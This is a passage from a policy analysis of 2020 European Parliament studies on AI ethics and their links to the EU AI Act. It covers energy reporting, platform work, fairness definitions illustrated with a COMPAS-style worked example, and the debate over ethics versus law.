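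This last suggestion resembles the brief's life-cycle analysis, but the committee gave the work to public authorities, while the brief emphasised monitoring and publication by companies. The resolution also lists the EU ethics guidelines, which already included environmental well-being as a requirement, so MEPs could have taken the subject from them.

Certification was another of the committee's central demands. A national authority would issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to a high-risk system that passed its assessment, and developers of other systems could apply for one voluntarily. The committee suggested requiring the certificate for bids on public contracts involving high-risk systems. The March options brief has no such certificate. The committee's draft did come close to the brief's burden of proof, because it would require developers, deployers and users to be able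 to show that a high-risk system met the safety requirements.

On inequality, the committee wrote that productivity gains should benefit workers and society as well as owners and shareholders, and asked for special attention to gig and platform work. It also suggested that developers might agree to publish the code and trained model when public money had paid for a significant part of a system. This is more practical than declaring all AI a common good, but it would apply to far fewer systems.

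The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not follow the committee's draft. The AI Act has no certificate of ethical compliance and no compulsory environmental assessment of high-risk systems. A web copy of the Act's text, *Recital (5)*, shows a footnote referring to the October 2020 resolution. Two citations therefore connect the March study to the Act, but neither links any of the study's options to an article of the law.

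### Energy in the AI Act

Parliament tried again to make energy monitoring compulsory during the negotiations. Its compromise text of May 2023, which a marketing trade body reproduced in FEDMA's *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023), would have required high-risk systems to record their energy consumption and to allow measurement of their environmental impact in every phase of their life. The final Act has no such rule for high-risk systems. Its energy provisions are more limited:

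- **Article 53 and Annex XI.** A company that provides a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, must document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If it does not know the figure, it can base an estimate on the computing resources used. It must give the documentation to regulators on request but does not have to publish it.
- **Article 40(2).** The Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy and resources that high-risk systems consume, and for standards on developing general-purpose models efficiently.
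- **Article 95.** The Commission's AI Office and the member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can include commitments to assess and reduce environmental effects.

Only the first of these makes a company record its energy use, and it sets no limit. The standards were not ready when Bundesnetzagentur wrote its guide, so the detailed documentation requirements were still undefined. According to SDIA, an alliance that promotes sustainable digital infrastructure, the Commission had sent its request for standards in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. SDIA considers the duties on companies "meager". The Commission has also consulted companies on how to measure energy during training and everyday use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The 2019 carbon figures did not include everyday use.

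The law firm White & Case sees a further incentive to use less energy. Its *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that energy consumption is one factor in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", a status that brings heavier duties. The incentive is probably weak, because energy consumption serves mainly to indicate how much computation went into the model, and a company that wants a more capable model will usually want more computation.

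The Act goes less far than the brief, requiring some monitoring but no public carbon footprint. A separate law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, makes operators of larger data centres report their energy use, but the figures are for whole data centres rather than individual models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In the text that negotiators agreed in May, the addition to Article 40(2) concerns standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. It does not concern energy.

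The Omnibus moved the EU closer to the brief's single regulator. Under the agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as certain systems used by police and banks. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems. The resemblance is only partial, because the brief called for a body that would guide national regulators, and the negotiators presented the change as part of simplifying the Act.

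### Platform work and company reporting

For data workers, the most relevant new law is the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. If the facts show that a digital platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers work done online, so it can protect a person in Spain or Poland who labels images through a platform.

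The directive offers limited help to the workers described in the brief. It applies only to work performed in the EU, and companies often send data labelling to poorer countries. A moderator employed by an outsourcing firm already has a contract, so the directive's presumption of employment changes nothing for them. The directive also doesn't limit how much violent material anyone has to watch, or require companies to make workers' contributions visible in their products. The committee's 2020 report mentions platform work, but that does not show that the March study influenced the directive, because delivery riders and drivers had already made the status of platform workers a political issue.

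In 2022 the EU replaced the rules of Directive 2014/95/EU, the brief's model for company reporting, with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which extended the reporting duty to many more companies. In 2025 it postponed the start by two years for companies that had not yet begun to report. In early 2026 it restricted the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

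The largest technology companies are well above those thresholds, but an AI developer with a few hundred employees falls below them, however much electricity its models use. Companies that report must cover energy, emissions and workers in their supply chains if they judge these subjects material, but they can give totals for the whole business without separating out AI. They do not have to show how they share the benefits of AI, which was the purpose of the reports the brief proposed.

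## The June 2020 study: turning principles into duties

Bird and colleagues looked for subjects that the EU guidelines had missed, while Van Wynsberghe asked what an organisation would have to do to follow the guidelines. At a conference session in June 2019, she said that about 44 sets of AI principles had been published and that the next step was to put them into practice, according to Digital Watch's *Ethics by design* (2019). Stix observed in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) that governments often fail to act on such principles in their policies.

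EPTA dates the project from April 2019 to June 2020, so it began a month after van Wynsberghe had presented her main proposals. The study probably did more to justify and develop those proposals than to discover them.

### Ethics as more than a source of principles

The study begins with what is new about AI, especially "black boxes" (systems whose decisions even their designers cannot explain) and the fairness of algorithms. It then argues, according to Kritikos, that ethics can do more in the AI debate than generate principles. A principle such as "respect privacy" identifies something valuable but does not settle what to do when privacy conflicts with safety, or whether respecting privacy requires the same thing everywhere.

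Mišić (2021), in *Ethics and governance in the digital age*, defends a similar view. Privacy within a family differs from privacy in public, so someone has to work out what privacy requires in each setting. Ethicists can also show which values people rely on to justify a design. Mišić thinks ethics checklists are often too strict and insensitive to context. The same objection would apply to van Wynsberghe's proposals if officials treated them as forms to fill in.

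Van Wynsberghe also treats AI as a "socio-technical system", made up of people and institutions as well as software. In the Houston teacher ratings case, the harm came as much from the administrators and the software company as from the program itself, so an inspector who examined only the code would miss much of it. Bird and colleagues reported that a federal judge later ruled that the program had violated the teachers' civil rights. They also cited Kroll's 2018 argument that people often find software inscrutable because of the power relations around it, and that how an organisation uses a tool can matter more than how the tool works.

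### Why "be fair" does not settle a design

COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows how little a principle can help people decide. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the program was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants than for white ones. Race was not an input, but the program could infer it from other information, such as addresses.

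To remove such a bias, a designer first has to decide what a fair result would be. Bird and colleagues listed four definitions from a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues:

- **Statistical parity.** Judges detain the same proportion of each group.
- **Conditional statistical parity.** Judges detain the same proportion of each group among people with the same legitimate risk factors, such as the number of previous convictions.
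- **Predictive equality.** Among people who would not have reoffended, judges detain the same proportion of each group.
- **Calibration.** Among people with the same risk score, the same proportion of each group reoffends.

Suppose a program gives each defendant a high or low score. Group A has 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers, while group B has 25 and 75. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffend if released, so the score is calibrated.

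If judges detain every high scorer, they detain 50 people from group A, including 20 who would not have reoffended. Another 40 non-reoffenders in that group have low scores and go free, so judges detain 20 of the group's 60 non-reoffenders, or 33%. In group B they detain 10 of 70, or 14%. Non-reoffenders in group A are more than twice as likely to be detained as those in group B, although the score means the same thing for everyone.

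Judges could remove the difference by releasing some of group A's high scorers at random. The table gives the average results.

| Rule | People detained (A / B) | Share of non-reoffenders detained (A / B) | Reoffenders released, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain every high scorer | 50 / 25 | 33% / 14% | 25 |
| Detain 25 high scorers from each group | 25 / 25 | 17% / 14% | 40 |
| Detain group A's high scorers only until the error rates match | about 21 / 25 | 14% / 14% | about 42 |

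The second rule achieves statistical parity, and the third achieves predictive equality. Both treat people with the same score differently depending on their group and release more people who go on to reoffend. If the score depends only on previous convictions, the first rule satisfies conditional statistical parity and the other two violate it.

The conflict comes from the groups' different rates of reoffending, 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Let *p* be the share of a group that would reoffend, *v* the share of its detainees who would, and *c* the share of its reoffenders whom judges detain. Then:

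share of non-reoffenders detained = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *c*

Under all three rules, *v* is 0.6 for both groups. Since *p* is higher in group A, the error rates can match only if *c* is lower there. Under the third rule, judges detain 32% of group A's reoffenders and 50% of group B's.

Bird and colleagues wrote that no algorithm can meet all four definitions, which is slightly too strong because the conflict disappears if both groups have the same mix of scores. But groups often differ, and then someone has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. The data may also be misleading, because courts can count arrests or convictions but not every offence. If police watch group A more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending may be too high. A designer told to "be fair" still has to decide which rule to choose and how far to trust the data.

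### AI as a social experiment

Van Wynsberghe describes the use of AI in society as an ongoing experiment, because nobody can know all its effects beforehand. According to Kritikos, she concludes that organisations should set ethical limits before they start, assess what they cannot know and monitor the system constantly. Testing a system once is not enough, particularly if it keeps learning, because the usual verification methods assume that a system will not change. Their results may no longer hold after the system has learned from new data.

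Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, where van Wynsberghe also worked, has likewise linked AI's unintended consequences to experimentation. In 2016 he proposed conditions for responsible experiments with new technologies. For example, those running an experiment should contain and monitor its risks and be able to stop it, and those exposed to it should know about it and be able to withdraw.

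Withdrawal is especially difficult in public services. Customers who distrust a shop's software can go to another shop, but people who need unemployment benefit cannot have a different state assess their claims. If they cannot refuse to take part, the experiment needs another justification, such as democratic approval and a way to contest its results. This strengthens van Wynsberghe's case for starting with the public sector. In 2018 the AI Now Institute at New York University went further and urged public agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using black-box systems.

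### The main policy options

Van Wynsberghe's options together form a sequence of checks, with the ethical decisions logged before anyone puts the system into use, according to EPTA.

A supplier could use a data hygiene certificate to show a public buyer that the data its system learned from met a quality standard. Bird and colleagues gave two examples of what can go wrong with such data. Workers sorted pictures for ImageNet, a large image collection, at 50 a minute, a pace that allows many mistakes. Another program seemed to recognise horses but was actually detecting a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. An auditor checking the pictures might have noticed the tag.

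Even clean data can be unsuitable for a particular use. Accurate records from a wealthy city may be a poor basis for predicting illness in a rural district, so a certificate would need to specify the uses it covers. The scheme would also need an independent body to issue and withdraw certificates. The Danish government was already working on data ethics seals in 2019, hoping that companies would compete on ethics. STOA later returned to the subject with a commissioned study, *Auditing the quality of datasets*, by de Miguel Beriain, Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues. The certificate in the October 2020 resolution was broader because it covered the compliance of a whole system.

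The next option requires an organisation to demonstrate clear goals for its use of AI. A city might want to shorten waiting times for housing, detect fraud or save money, and each goal would need a different measure of success. If officials write the goal down at the start, others can later judge whether the system achieved it and ask whether the software measures the right thing. In Houston, for example, students' test scores were an uncertain measure of how well their teachers taught.

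The ethical technology assessment is the central check. Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed the method in 2006 for new technologies in general and listed nine subjects to consider, including privacy, power, sustainability and justice. They wanted assessors to keep talking with developers instead of giving a single verdict at the end. Van Wynsberghe uses the method to find ethical problems from the outset. For the risk score above, an assessment would show that the definitions of fairness conflict and identify who would be worse off under each choice.

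The organisation then responds with an accountability report, in which it must explain what it did about the problems the assessment found. A court service, for example, could record that it chose equal error rates, why it did so, who approved the choice and how many more reoffenders it expected to release. An auditor could later compare that forecast with the results.

Kritikos considered the certificate, the statement of goals and the accountability report the most applicable options in the debate about regulation. With any of them, an organisation can still document a bad decision thoroughly and go ahead with it. Such records help the people affected only if they can read them and act on what they find. In a February presentation on STOA's earlier work, Karapiperis (2020) listed options for algorithmic impact assessments that included public participation and an opportunity to challenge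 failures.

Public buyers can require these steps by refusing to sign contracts that omit them. In the same period, DataEthics.eu's *Recommendations. White Paper on Data Ethics in Public Procurement* proposed that buyers investigate a planned AI system and its possible suppliers before purchase. The European Commission's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023) later offered draft terms that a public body could attach to its contract. The parties could also extend these terms to algorithms that do not count as AI.

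### Who does the work and who pays for it

Van Wynsberghe acknowledged three practical concerns about her scheme: who would carry out the assessment and what role ethicists would have in it, whether small and medium-sized companies could afford it, and whether one procedure could suit every sector.

An organisation's own staff know how it works but have reasons to approve a project their managers want. Outside ethicists are more independent, but they may not understand the software or the service, and they still depend on the client for payment. A reasonable division of work would have engineers explain the system, officials explain its use and an ethicist lead the assessment, with a named official responsible for the decision. Without that official, the organisation could treat the ethicist's signature as permission and stop thinking about the problem.

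Cost is a harder problem, because a small supplier needs much the same paperwork as a large one but has fewer contracts to spread the expense over. A public buyer could pay for the assessment, or suppliers could reuse parts of an earlier one. Reuse has limits, because software that is harmless for sorting letters may be dangerous for deciding benefit claims.

A single procedure for all sectors has the same difficulty. A common core makes assessments comparable, but the questions need to change with the setting. ETAPAS's *European trustworthy AI assessment methodologies*, a policy brief on AI in the public sector, recommended tailoring assessments to each sector, starting at the design stage and involving users. These recommendations are compatible with van Wynsberghe's approach, but each adds work.

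### Did ethics take the place of law?

A month before the June study came out, van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020), in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, criticised the EU's growing reliance on ethics. They traced the trend to biotechnology, for which the Commission created an ethics advisory group in 1991. In digital policy, supporters of ethics presented it as flexible and the law as slow and rigid. Van Dijk and Casiraghi warned that this could weaken existing legal safeguards. They noted that the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines had strong industry representation, and that its ethical work was to guide decisions about future legislation.

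Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, argued that the real purpose of many corporate ethics boards was to prevent regulation or limit its scope. They thought ethical puzzles could also distract people from decisions that authorities had already made. The public debated whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash instead of asking why authorities let Uber test poorly developed cars on public roads. Delacroix and Wagner also objected that the 2018 draft of the EU guidelines reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good". Such a principle gives a judge almost nothing to apply, whereas a person can ask a court to protect a right such as freedom of expression.

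Van Wynsberghe's options address part of this criticism. Delacroix and Wagner complained that declarations on AI did not assign responsibility to anyone, which an accountability report would do. Van Dijk and Casiraghi also acknowledged that ethics can become binding through a regulation or a contract. For example, ethics experts review EU-funded research projects before they start, and the Commission can block payments to researchers who break the rules. A public buyer could block payments to a supplier in the same way.

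A purely voluntary certificate would not answer the objection, and contracts answer it only in part. The public body that buys a system can enforce the contract, but it may be unwilling to expose a project it chose and paid for, and the person the system harms is usually not a party to the contract. Enforcement therefore needs an outside authority and rights that individuals can use, which only legislation can reliably provide.

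Ethics is still needed, because more than one of the rules in the fairness example might be lawful, and officials would have to decide which was best. For this reason, Mišić argued that legal compliance is not enough, while Delacroix and Wagner wanted ethics to be the law's "critical best friend".

### Similar duties in the AI Act

The AI Act contains enforceable requirements similar to much of what van Wynsberghe proposed, but only for high-risk systems. These include many of the systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits, school admissions or asylum claims. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it.

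| Option in the June study | Closest rule in the AI Act | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Data hygiene certificate | Article 10 | The provider examines where data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and whether they contain gaps or biases |
| Clear goals | Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider documents the system's purpose, what it optimises and the main design choices before marketing it |
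| Ethical technology assessment | Article 27 | The deployer assesses risks to fundamental rights before first use |
| Accountability report | Articles 27 and 49 | The deployer sends the results to a supervisory authority, and public authorities register a summary |

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Tying these requirements to the system's purpose avoids the problem of a certificate that ignores how a buyer will use the data. But the Act does not create a separate certificate for data, and providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products check their own compliance.

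The technical documentation under Article 11 must include the reasons for key design choices and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. It must also cover tests for potentially discriminatory effects. The provider of a risk score would have to explain its choices, but the Act does not specify which definition of fairness to adopt. Small companies can use a simplified form, which partly addresses the concern about cost.

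Article 27 is the closest match. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Their assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must update the assessment if circumstances change.

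The Article 27 assessment is narrower than an ethical technology assessment, since a deployer can complete it without considering environmental effects or whether the service needs AI at all. It also does not require deployers to consult the people affected. But it refers to rights that courts already protect, which addresses one of Delacroix and Wagner's objections. Providers that break the rules on data or documentation risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

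In February 2020, four months before van Wynsberghe's study appeared, the Commission's white paper had already suggested requirements on training data and record-keeping. The resemblance therefore does not show that her study influenced these articles.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the three articles applies yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education, policing and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

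Other parts of the Act are in force. Its original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The changes were controversial before they became law. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”* reports that a February 2026 study for the Parliament's internal market committee found that the Commission's proposals tended to weaken EU standards on data protection and AI supervision. The study's finding concerns the proposals, not the text that the Parliament and the Council later agreed.

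Because of the delay, no public body has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so there is no record of whether the duty leads officials to change or abandon a system. Organisations with little money or expertise may find it difficult to prepare. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief “AI Ethics from Principles to Practice”* warns that regulations such as the AI Act often lack practical guidance, particularly for smaller organisations.

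The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Until the duties apply, a public body can still use the contract to require a supplier to document its data and design choices.
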